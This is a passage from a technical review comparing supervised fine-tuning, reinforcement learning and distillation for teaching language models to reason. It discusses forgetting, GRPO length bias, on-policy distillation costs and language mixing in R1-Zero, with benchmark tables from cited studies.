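The 24B Mistral model also complicates the claim that RL only sharpens what a base model can already do. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts. After RL, the Mistral model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model on two competition benchmarks, even with 128 attempts per problem. RL may have had more to add than in a Qwen model because the Mistral base model's responses hardly ever included self-checking. But the base model may also have failed many attempts because it handled the prompt badly, which would widen the gap without any new reasoning.

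Responses can also grow longer simply because of a bias in GRPO, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found. GRPO divides each rollout's contribution to the update by the rollout's length. If one of four rollouts is correct, each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Each token in a wrong rollout then receives a weight of about −0.0012 if the rollout has 500 tokens, but only −0.00012 if it has 5,000. Long wrong answers therefore get a weaker penalty per token than short ones, and the model can shift toward producing them. Several widely used PPO implementations have the same flaw.

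Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. It kept wrong answers from growing ever longer, and it did not lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which then scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 (13 of 30 problems). They also found that R1-Zero's responses contained more reflection than its base model's, but that responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. The growth in response length that DeepSeek reports is therefore a poor measure of how much R1-Zero's reasoning improved.

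### What each method makes a model forget

The argument about side effects rests mainly on two studies that compare SFT and RL directly. *Retaining by Doing* uses four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three tasks: following instructions (IF-Eval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers trained each model on one task and measured how far its accuracy fell on the other two, as well as on competition mathematics and two sets of safety tests. For SFT they used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and for RL they used GRPO.

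The table shows results for the two largest models, in percentage points. A negative loss means the model improved on the other tasks.

| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IF-Eval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
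| Qwen2.5 7B, IF-Eval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT with a lower learning rate (smaller updates) caused less forgetting but also taught the model less. SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampled once before training, still caused a lot of forgetting. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting. This method takes less compute than full RL, and its results support the paper's conclusion that on-policy data matters most.

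*RL's Razor* used a 3B Qwen2.5 model that already followed instructions. The researchers trained dozens of versions on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with different settings, to compare SFT and RL at equal accuracy on the new task. RL left scores on six unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics. In the chemistry task, SFT on 7B and 14B models involved the same trade-off between accuracy on the new task and scores on the other benchmarks.

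The paper traces forgetting to the distance between the trained model π and the starting model π₀, measured on questions *x* from the new task:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is 0 if the two models give every response *y* the same probability, and grows as the trained model becomes less likely to give responses that the starting model would have given. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods in a small image-recognition task, and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the network's parameters had moved explained no more than 58% in the image task.

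A small example shows why RL tends to stay close to the original model. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, correct solution A 30% of the time and correct solution B 10% of the time. RL rewards A and B equally. If it removes the wrong answers and keeps the balance between A and B, the model ends up with 75% A and 25% B. *RL's Razor* proves that this is the closest distribution to the original with perfect accuracy, as measured by the reverse KL divergence, KL(new ‖ original), which is log(1/0.4), or about 0.9. If the SFT examples all use solution B, the model moves to 100% B, a distance of log(1/0.1), or about 2.3, for the same accuracy. The proof that RL training reaches the closest distribution relies on assumptions that neural networks don't fully satisfy.

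SFT therefore need not be destructive if the examples are close to what the model would write. In the image task, SFT on the fully correct set of labels closest to the model's own outputs caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on text from an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off. This result is relevant to R1 because its cold-start examples came from a model trained from the same base, although DeepSeek then rewrote them. Examples from an unrelated teacher would probably disturb the model more.

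Distance and forgetting are less closely correlated in *Retaining by Doing* (0.52). When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on MMLU, for example, SFT on another model's answers moved it further than SFT on its own answers but caused less forgetting. The correlation pools three tasks with very different typical distances, which would weaken it even if the link were strong within each task. In both studies, RL moved the models less than SFT and caused less forgetting.

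This evidence bears only indirectly on the order of training, because both studies started from models that had already been through SFT and neither followed the new SFT with RL. They therefore can't show whether a cold start leaves the final model with fewer abilities. Results for RL from a base model are also mixed. R1-Zero became worse at following instructions than its base model, but the 32B model of Hu and colleagues improved slightly on MMLU, from 83.3% to 84.9%. It also scored 74.4% on the harder MMLU-Pro, compared with 69.2% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version.

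The two arguments for skipping SFT partly conflict. If RL preserves old abilities by staying close to the starting model, it is less likely to discover ways of reasoning far from those in the human text the model learned from. A long run such as R1-Zero's, in which the reference copy is updated during training, may move much further from the starting model than the short runs in these studies, but it may also forget more. In a simulation in *Retaining by Doing*, RL began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

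### Reasoning already present in the base model

The most serious objection to this view is that RL "without demonstrations" may depend on demonstrations in the pretraining data. Pretraining and SFT both teach a model to predict the next token, so a base model pretrained on many worked solutions has already had some of the training that a cold start provides.

DeepSeek concedes much of this. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some web pages in the pretraining data contained answers from OpenAI's models, and that the data also included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of written reasoning. It credits these examples with enabling the base model to produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

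Liu and colleagues looked for such habits in base models by giving them 500 MATH questions. Without a special prompt, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer, as expected of a model that only continues text. With R1-Zero's prompt, it answered and sometimes reflected. In one response, it stopped partway through a calculation, wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking" and started again. So this behavior was already present before RL, which made it more common in R1-Zero.

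The Qwen2.5 models behaved more like finished assistants and answered every question when given only the question. Qwen2.5-Math 7B averaged 38.2% on five benchmarks this way, compared with 23.8% when the prompt included four worked examples, the usual method for base models. Qwen's developers included question-and-answer data from chat models in its pretraining. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on text that joined each question directly to its answer, which would make it similar to a fine-tuned model before any SFT.

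The prompt used to measure the baseline affects how much of an improvement can be attributed to RL. With R1-Zero's prompt, the same Qwen model scored 0.0%, so an RL run that started from that prompt could gain 38 points just by recovering what the model could do with no prompt. Even a better baseline can overstate the gain. Zeng and colleagues report that RL raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B from 63.6% to 80.2% on MATH-500, but Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from the model before RL by leaving out the prompt. Measured from that score, the gain would be about 11 points instead of 17.

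Memorised test questions are a separate and smaller concern for R1-Zero. DeepSeek removed about 6 million mathematical texts that shared a run of ten words with a test question or solution, but admits that this method misses paraphrases. AIME 2024 took place before the base model's knowledge cutoff of July 2024, so the training data could have included discussions of its problems. CNMO 2024 took place after the cutoff, and R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it.

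The results outside the Qwen family are the best answer to the objection. Mistral Small 24B almost never checked its work before RL and did so regularly afterward. But a behavior that is rare in a model's responses may still have been common in its training data, perhaps in contexts unlike the prompt. Mistral 7B, which dates from 2023 and was presumably trained on less chatbot-written text, never developed these behaviors. It was also the weakest of the ten models at mathematics, which could explain the failure equally well.

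Despite this objection, a developer who already has a capable base model can often skip the SFT stage, wherever the model's habits came from. The stronger claim, that reward alone can teach a model to reason at length without examples to imitate, remains unproven. The choice of base model may also matter more than whether to run SFT before RL. Liu and colleagues found that extra pretraining on mathematics raised the level that Llama 3.2 3B could reach through RL, and such pretraining is itself a form of imitation.

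### What a clean test would require

For a clean test, researchers need pretraining data they can search and control. They could pretrain several copies of one small model on collections that differ only in their amounts of chat data, machine-written text and step-by-step reasoning, then give every copy the same RL training. If the copy pretrained without such text learned to check and backtrack and improved as much as the others, reward alone would be enough to explain the result. If it stalled, the amount of reasoning text the other copies needed to improve would show how much RL depends on imitation.

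Using only text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would be simpler, but it would remove only machine-written examples. People were already correcting themselves in forum posts and working through problems step by step in textbooks. The most thorough version would have to filter out that material while keeping enough mathematics for the model to solve some problems, since it learns nothing from RL when every rollout fails.

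Each copy would also need the prompt that suits it best, so that the gains attributed to RL don't come from making up for a bad prompt. Researchers would have to measure pass@k and the rate of each reasoning behavior before RL, test on problems published after the pretraining data was collected, and repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

The three replications from 2025 could not meet these conditions because the companies behind Qwen, Llama and Mistral have not released their pretraining data. The Olmo project publishes its data, and its 7-billion-parameter RL-Zero model is a starting point for such a test.

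## The case for copying a stronger model when the learner is small

The arguments for and against a cold start both assume that a model will learn much of its reasoning through RL. Other researchers think a small model should learn most of its reasoning by distillation from a stronger one, with RL as an optional later refinement.

RL still matters here, but mainly for training the teacher. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why using RL on the teacher and having the student copy it might save effort. RL uses most of its compute on search, in which the model tries small variations on its existing strategies and finds better ones by luck. Once one model has found a good strategy, another can learn it without going through all the intermediate ones.

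### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples from R1's second round of SFT, using two or three passes through the data and no RL. The table gives the results reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, in percent.

| Distilled model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
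| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

In the same tests, the chat model GPT-4o scored 9.3% on AIME and 74.6% on MATH-500, so even the 1.5B model beat it at mathematics. But GPT-4o scored 49.9% on GPQA Diamond and 32.9% on LiveCodeBench, well above the 1.5B model. A very small model may learn a way of working through mathematics more easily than the knowledge that science questions require.

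To test whether RL could do as well, DeepSeek trained the 32B Qwen2.5 base model by RL alone for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. This model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for the distilled model. It also trailed on GPQA Diamond (55.0% against 62.1%) and LiveCodeBench (40.2% against 57.2%), but only slightly on MATH-500. A poor training run probably doesn't explain the gap, because Hu and colleagues got almost the same AIME score when they applied RL to the same base model.

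The comparison doesn't count the RL that produced the teacher. A developer who can download R1 doesn't have to repeat that training, so distillation is the obvious choice. But the result doesn't show that imitation is a better way to discover reasoning, since the distilled model benefited from RL on a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL.

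DeepSeek compared distillation with RL at 32B, which is not small, and published no matching comparison at 7B. However, other groups applied RL to Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the base of DeepSeek's distilled 7B model. Zeng and colleagues reached 80.2% on MATH-500, compared with 92.8% for the distilled model. Liu and colleagues reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.5%. The distilled model scored higher both times, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the projects used different data, prompts and amounts of compute.

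### Conflicting results at 7 billion parameters

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that RL alone brought no meaningful gain on AIME in early trials with 7B and 16B models. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only after moving to 32B, 230B and 671B models, and it recommends that others use large models to test RL without SFT.

Yet DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math 7B by RL alone for about 10,000 steps, and it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose this base model because Alibaba had released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Qwen2-Math's pretraining data could have contained answers from ordinary chat models, but not a reasoning model's output.

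The most likely explanation is that the base models differed in ability. DeepSeek doesn't name the 7B model that failed, but Qwen2-Math specialises in mathematics and probably solved enough training problems for GRPO to learn from. The experiments of Zeng and colleagues fit this explanation, because RL clearly improved Qwen2.5 7B on AIME but left Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B near zero. However, DeepSeek-Math 7B also stayed near zero, so specialising in mathematics is not enough by itself. The quality or amount of the pretraining data may matter more.

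DeepSeek's method may also have improved between the two experiments. The failed runs date from the initial phase of the project, and DeepSeek doesn't report their settings. It does report that limiting GRPO's updates too tightly harms performance, and it may have learned this only later.

The successful result is also less impressive than the comparison suggests. DeepSeek measured the gain against the instruction-tuned version, but RL started from the base model, whose score it doesn't report. The RL model's 22.3% is less than half the distilled 7B model's score, although the distilled model had a newer base. RL alone can work at 7B with a suitable base model, but distillation can still be the better choice.

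### What reinforcement learning adds after distillation

DeepSeek expected that RL would substantially improve its distilled models, but left that work to other researchers. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, took it up at Microsoft with Phi-4-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. They trained it in four steps:

1. **Large-scale distillation.** They gathered about 10 million responses to 1.6 million questions, many of them newly sampled from R1. They kept the correct ones and trained on them until accuracy on a separate set of questions stopped rising.
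2. **Selective distillation.** They fine-tuned the model on a smaller, more difficult selection from the same data. Each example now stood alone instead of sharing a sequence with others, so that the model learned when to stop.
3. **Preference training.** Incorrect responses, which the first two steps had discarded, became useful here. The researchers paired them with correct answers to the same questions and applied DPO to make the correct ones more likely.
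4. **RL.** The model then practised on problems with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| After step | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini before training | 10.0 | 71.8 | 36.9 |
| Large-scale distillation | 30.0 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| Selective distillation | 43.3 | 89.3 | 48.3 |
| Preference training | 50.0 | 93.6 | 49.0 |
| RL | 57.5 | 94.6 | 52.0 |

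Distillation accounts for about 33 of the 47.5 points gained on AIME, and RL for 7.5. RL's contribution is uncertain because each score averages only three passes over 30 problems. In the same evaluation, DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B scored 43.3%, about 7 points lower than DeepSeek had reported, so measurement alone can produce a difference of this size. RL also came last, after the easiest gains had been made. It might have added more if it had come right after the first step, but the experiment did not test other orders.

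RL added more in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), where Alibaba's Qwen team applied it to an 8B model after SFT on a teacher's output. The model's AIME 2024 score, averaged over 64 attempts, rose from 55.0% to 67.6%. Pass@64 stayed at 90.0%, so the model became more reliable without solving a wider range of problems.

For even smaller models, Xu and colleagues point to DeepScaleR, which supports scaling up RL on distilled models and suggests gradually raising the limit on response length. They caution that a little distillation may not be enough to start with, since Phi-4-Mini got worse after SFT on either of two well-known datasets of about 1,000 examples or fewer.

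Phi-4-Mini's training follows the usual order of SFT before RL. Its SFT stage differs from a cold start mainly in scale. DeepSeek used a few thousand examples to prepare R1 for RL, whereas Microsoft used as much distillation as Phi-4-Mini could benefit from.

### On-policy distillation

Ordinary distillation trains the student on text that the teacher wrote. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions where a beginner gets stuck. It compares RL to playing without a coach and learning only whether you won each game, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade every move.

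One round of training works as follows:

1. The student writes a response *y* to a question *x*, as in RL.
2. The teacher reads the response. For each token, it computes the probability that it would have given that token at that point in the student's text.
3. The algorithm compares this with the student's own probability. *Muted Distillation* (2026) gives the standard formula for the advantage of the *t*-th token, where π with subscript *T* is the teacher and with subscript *S* the student:

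$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

4. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.
5. The updated student writes new responses.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.9, the advantage is log(0.9/0.5), or about +0.59. If the teacher would have given it 0.01, the advantage is about −3.9. When the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is 0. On average, these updates reduce the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher).

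GRPO, in contrast, gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Thinking Machines illustrates the difference with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The correct answer is zero, because the ice melts, but a 4B student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the preceding tokens.

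This method needs no answer key, and it can use unfinished responses because each token gets its own score. It also takes fairly little compute, because the student generates the responses and the teacher can score a whole response in one pass instead of generating text token by token. Comparing the two models' probabilities for every possible token would give richer feedback, but *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that this takes a lot of memory when responses are long, so many implementations score only the token that the student generated.

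The scores can be very uneven. If the teacher gives a token a probability of one in a million where the student gave 0.5, the advantage is about −13, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* found many scores near zero and a long tail of strongly negative ones. *Stabilizing On-Policy Distillation for MLLM Reasoning with Global Normalization* (2026) rescales the scores within each batch because the raw values can make updates grow out of control.

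On-policy distillation replaces RL with a teacher's scores, but it usually still starts with SFT, and for the same reason. Thinking Machines explains that SFT can make new kinds of text likely, while the on-policy step selects among things the student already sometimes writes. The Qwen team also begins with SFT on teachers' responses to give small models basic reasoning skills.

### Accuracy and cost

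The Qwen team compared RL with on-policy distillation on an 8B model, starting both from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and using only mathematics and programming questions. *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives these results:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher output | 55.0 | 90.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | not reported |
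| SFT, then RL | 67.6 | 90.0 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| SFT, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the GPU hours. The Qwen3 Technical Report also concludes that the method expands the range of problems the student can solve, because pass@64 rose. But AIME has 30 problems a year, so the rise from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 is one problem, as is the rise on AIME 2025. The advantage in ordinary accuracy is much better supported.

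Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 models this way, from 0.6B to 14B, along with a 30B model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. It used the cold start and reasoning RL that Verma describes for the largest models, which then served as teachers. The team estimates that the full process would have taken about ten times as many GPU hours for each small model.

Thinking Machines repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 questions with answers from another reasoning model brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, and on-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps. Extrapolating from the SFT results, the company estimated that SFT alone would need about 2 million questions to reach 70%. On-policy distillation took about 9 times less compute than this if the SFT examples already existed, and about 30 times less if a teacher model had to generate them.

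Those savings depend on an estimate for SFT, since the company didn't carry out the longer SFT run. It didn't run RL for this comparison either, but estimated from the Qwen team's figures that RL would take about as much compute as SFT on 2 million questions.

A separate experiment shows how much of the saving comes from the more detailed feedback. Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B-Base by RL with no added SFT, then used the resulting model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher on AIME in fewer than 10 steps, whereas RL had taken 70. Overall, training the copy used 50 to 100 times less compute than the RL. Because both models started from the same base, the teacher's only advantage was what it had learned by RL. The saving therefore depends on someone having already done that RL training.

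In *Lightning OPD*, Wu, Han and Cai further reduce the compute needed by calculating the teacher's probabilities before training, so the teacher doesn't have to run alongside the student. Their version is about four times as fast as the standard method and brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 69.9% on AIME 2024 in 30 GPU hours. They also found that SFT and on-policy distillation should use the same teacher, because switching teachers biases the updates in a way that precomputing can't correct.

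### Who uses it in 2026

Distillation from a larger model remains common for small models. Alibaba used it for the small versions of Qwen3-VL, which also process images, and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) credits it with greatly reducing cost and effort. *Finding the Evidence* (2026) calls on-policy distillation (OPD) the dominant way to teach small models to reason. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes adding OPD to Miles, a framework for RL training. Users can now train a student on the teacher's scores alone or combine them with GRPO or PPO.

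Many prominent adopters, however, use on-policy distillation to combine models instead of shrinking one. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which learns from more than ten specialised teachers. According to VESSL AI, an AI infrastructure company, DeepSeek-V4 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash also use it to merge specialists, while Qwen3 uses it for compression. These examples show that the method works at scale, but they are weak evidence about what suits a small model. DeepSeek-V4's specialist teachers also went through RL.

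### When there is no suitable teacher

A developer can distil only what some available model already does. Ordinary distillation requires the teacher's text, and on-policy distillation also requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens. Any open-weight model can supply those probabilities, but a commercial service that returns only text can't.

The teacher doesn't have to be larger. Thinking Machines used Qwen3-8B as the teacher in its main experiment because it performed slightly better than the 32B model, though the company calculated compute as if it had used the 32B model. Qwen3-8B had itself learned from larger models. In self-distillation, a model can teach itself if the copy acting as teacher gets extra information. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) describes methods that show the teacher a verified answer or a successful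 solution to help it judge the student's attempt. These methods don't need a stronger model, but they again require checked answers.

### When the teacher is too far ahead

A strong teacher may also write reasoning that a small student can't follow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the small model learnability gap, drawing on 2025 work by Li and colleagues. In that work, small students did not consistently benefit from long chains of thought and learned more from the shorter reasoning of weaker teachers. Long solutions may be too complex for them or too unlike their own writing.

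DeepSeek's 1.5B model gained a lot from R1's long solutions, so the gap between student and teacher doesn't always prevent learning. The amount of data may partly explain why results differ. Phi-4-Mini got worse after SFT on about a thousand long examples but improved greatly after training on millions of R1's responses. With few examples, a small model may copy the length and style of the reasoning without learning to use it. These experiments didn't test this explanation directly, and the models and teachers also differed.

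Findings differ on the best length of reasoning. Yu and colleagues cite a finding that accuracy is highest at a middle length, which is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. By that account, a weak model would need longer reasoning, whereas the learnability gap suggests giving it shorter examples. Both could be true if long reasoning is hard for a small model to learn by imitation but helps once the model can produce it.

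One remedy is to choose examples that suit the student. Yu and colleagues describe methods that select the teacher responses to which the student already assigns the highest probability, or that leave out questions far too difficult for it. On-policy distillation instead trains the student on its own responses, which match its level, and the teacher only scores them. But the teacher's scores may be less useful on text it would rarely generate.

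Student size still matters. In *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the finished 8B and 4B models scored 76.0% and 73.8% on AIME 2024, while the 1.7B model scored 48.3% and the 0.6B model 10.7%. The base models already differed in ability before distillation, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the size gap. Later progress also makes it risky to treat the scores as a limit on what small models can do. Raschka reports in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that a 3B model scored 94.3% on AIME 2026.

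### Can a student surpass its teacher?

Copying may also limit how good the student can become. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) points out that a student does best on the on-policy distillation objective by matching the teacher exactly. If the teacher scores a wrong step above a correct one, training pushes the student toward the wrong step. RL that checks only the final answer doesn't use the teacher's scores, so it can in principle reward a solution that the teacher would never have written.

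Small models often score below this ceiling. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek's distilled 32B model scored 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1, and the distilled 7B model scored 24 points below R1. Qwen3-8B scored 76.0%, compared with 81.4% for Qwen3-32B, one of the two teachers for the smaller Qwen3 models. A student this far below its teacher has more to gain from copying it better than from being free to surpass it.

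The limit matters more once a student has nearly caught up, or when it specialises in a task the teacher is weak at. A developer can then add RL after distillation, as Microsoft did with Phi-4-Mini, or reward correct answers and agreement with the teacher at the same time.

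## Is text from reinforcement learning alone harder to read, and does fine-tuning cure it?

The first reason people usually give for SFT before RL is that RL alone produces text that is hard to read. This complaint comes mainly from DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero and covers mixed languages, unexplained answers, poor layout, repetition, and wording that a reader can't follow. SFT works well against some of these faults and poorly against others.

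### What DeepSeek reported about R1-Zero

DeepSeek's most specific complaint about readability is that R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* also mentions that R1-Zero's closing summary contained only the final answer, where a user would expect a short worked solution. The paper mentions repetition and poor layout only as faults that DeepSeek screened for before using R1-Zero's solutions as cold-start data, and it doesn't say how many solutions failed. Its main remark on wording is about R1-Zero's choice of pronouns, which hardly makes the reasoning difficult to follow.

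The paper reports no direct readability score from human or model judges. R1-Zero scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, below its base model's 58.6%, but that test measures instruction following rather than readability.

AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard come closer to measuring readability. In both, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to open-ended requests with those of another model. R1-Zero scored 24.7% and 53.6%, while Dev1, the base model after the cold start, scored 50.1% and 77.0%. However, DeepSeek showed the judge only the final summary, to keep the length of the reasoning from influencing it, so the scores don't measure whether anyone could follow R1-Zero's reasoning. Its low scores probably reflect its bare answers and its lack of practice with ordinary requests.

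### Why a reward for the answer leaves the text free

Suppose a model receives a question *x*, writes reasoning *z* and then gives an answer *y*. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the chance of a given answer as

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\pi(z \mid x)$$

When only correctness is rewarded, RL trains the model to produce correct answers more often, however the reasoning is written. Reasoning in plain English and reasoning in a private shorthand receive the same average reward if they lead to the correct answer equally often. R1-Zero's format reward required tags around the reasoning but did not constrain the text between them. SFT, by contrast, trains the model to predict every token of the example reasoning, so readable examples train it to write readably.

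Sullivan and Koller prove this. They define language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output, much as *RL's Razor* measured forgetting by the distance from the starting model. They show that drift has no upper limit under RL with a correctness reward, while under SFT it has a limit that depends on the examples and the starting model. The RL result holds for any starting model, including a fine-tuned one, so a cold start can't guarantee that the text will stay readable after RL.

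The proof shows only that drift is possible. RL tends to keep a model close to its starting point, and a base model mostly writes ordinary language, so Sullivan and Koller expect little drift when RL can draw on reasoning the model already has. They expect more when the model has to discover a new way of solving the task, because it then moves further from its starting point and the reward doesn't constrain its wording.

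Language mixing has a simpler possible cause, which DeepSeek suspects is that the pretraining data of R1-Zero's base model were mostly Chinese and English. Either language may be useful at a given moment to a model that is proficient in both. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, give the example of a Chinese response that uses the English word "undefined" for division by zero. The word takes one token instead of two and is less ambiguous than the Chinese alternatives. They also found switches to English for technical terms and for set phrases such as "Final Answer". Sometimes a model changed language entirely when it was stuck, but often still failed to solve the problem.

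### Counting language switches

Li and colleagues gave English and Chinese versions of MATH-500 to models from two families. A program counted changes of language, ignoring formulas and common mathematical terms. The table shows the results for Chinese questions. QwQ is a series of reasoning models from Alibaba.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Responses with mixed languages (%) | Switches per response |
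|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 14.8 | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | SFT, RL on human preferences | 8.8 | 0.36 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RL on checked answers | 77.4 | 7.22 |
| QwQ-32B | Includes RL on checked answers | 29.2 | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT, RL on human preferences | 8.4 | 0.39 |
| R1-Zero | RL on checked answers alone | 10.9 | 0.21 |
| R1 | SFT and RL, two rounds of each | 27.1 | 4.39 |
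| Distilled Llama 8B | SFT on R1's training text | 23.6 | 2.46 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | SFT on R1's training text | 21.2 | 1.94 |

All of these models answered English questions with almost no language mixing. On Chinese questions, the models trained by RL on checked answers usually mixed languages more than ordinary chat models did, and Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of RL triggers the mixing. They call the conclusion preliminary because most of the models had also received other training.

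R1-Zero is the exception. It mixed languages less often than R1, which contradicts DeepSeek's account. Li and colleagues suggest that their decoding method may explain this. They always took the most probable next token, whereas DeepSeek sampled from the probabilities. DeepSeek avoids their method for long reasoning because it increases repetition and makes results vary widely between checkpoints. But when R1-Zero did switch, it stayed in the other language longer, so that language made up 0.82% of its tokens, against 0.38% for R1.

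The count doesn't show which model is easier to read, because it includes switches that don't hurt readability, such as an English "Final Answer" at the end of a Chinese response. But it doesn't support the idea that SFT cures language mixing either. R1 had two rounds of SFT and a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek removed mixed-language reasoning from the text used to train the distilled models, but those models still mixed languages in more than a fifth of their responses to Chinese questions.

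### Does mixing languages help a model reason?

If mixing languages improves accuracy, suppressing it should lower accuracy. To test this, Li and colleagues blocked every English word while QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, a statistically significant drop. On 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, the same restriction raised accuracy. The model may solve this type of problem better in Chinese, in which case switching to English would hurt its accuracy. Blocking tokens may also lower accuracy regardless of whether mixing helps, by interrupting sentences the model has already begun.

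They then trained a small classifier to determine, from the model's internal activations, when to prevent or force a switch. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the Chinese examination, averaged over five splits of the problems. With standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points, these gains are modest evidence that well-chosen switches help.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 languages and found that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese characters improved accuracy. Both studies are consistent with the idea that a model reasons best in its strongest languages and that switching sometimes lets it use them. If so, mixing would help in some cases but would not be necessary for good reasoning.

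### Small models trained by reinforcement learning alone

Sullivan and Koller made the most direct comparison for small models. They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K's grade-school word problems, using either RL alone or SFT on the dataset's worked solutions. They repeated each method five times per model.

The researchers measured legibility by using three small instruction-tuned models as readers. Each reader was given the first part of a solution, without the question, and predicted the answer the solution would reach. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The researchers cut each solution at ten places, from the beginning to nine tenths of the way through, and compared the resulting curves for RL and SFT. In the table, a negative difference means the readers followed the SFT model's text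 better.

| Base model | Accuracy before (%) | After RL (%) | After SFT (%) | Legibility difference, RL minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 23 | 32 | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 | 12 | 24 | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20 | 79 | 63 | 0.02 |

The differences hardly changed when the researchers compared versions of similar accuracy, so the higher accuracy of the fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models doesn't explain them.

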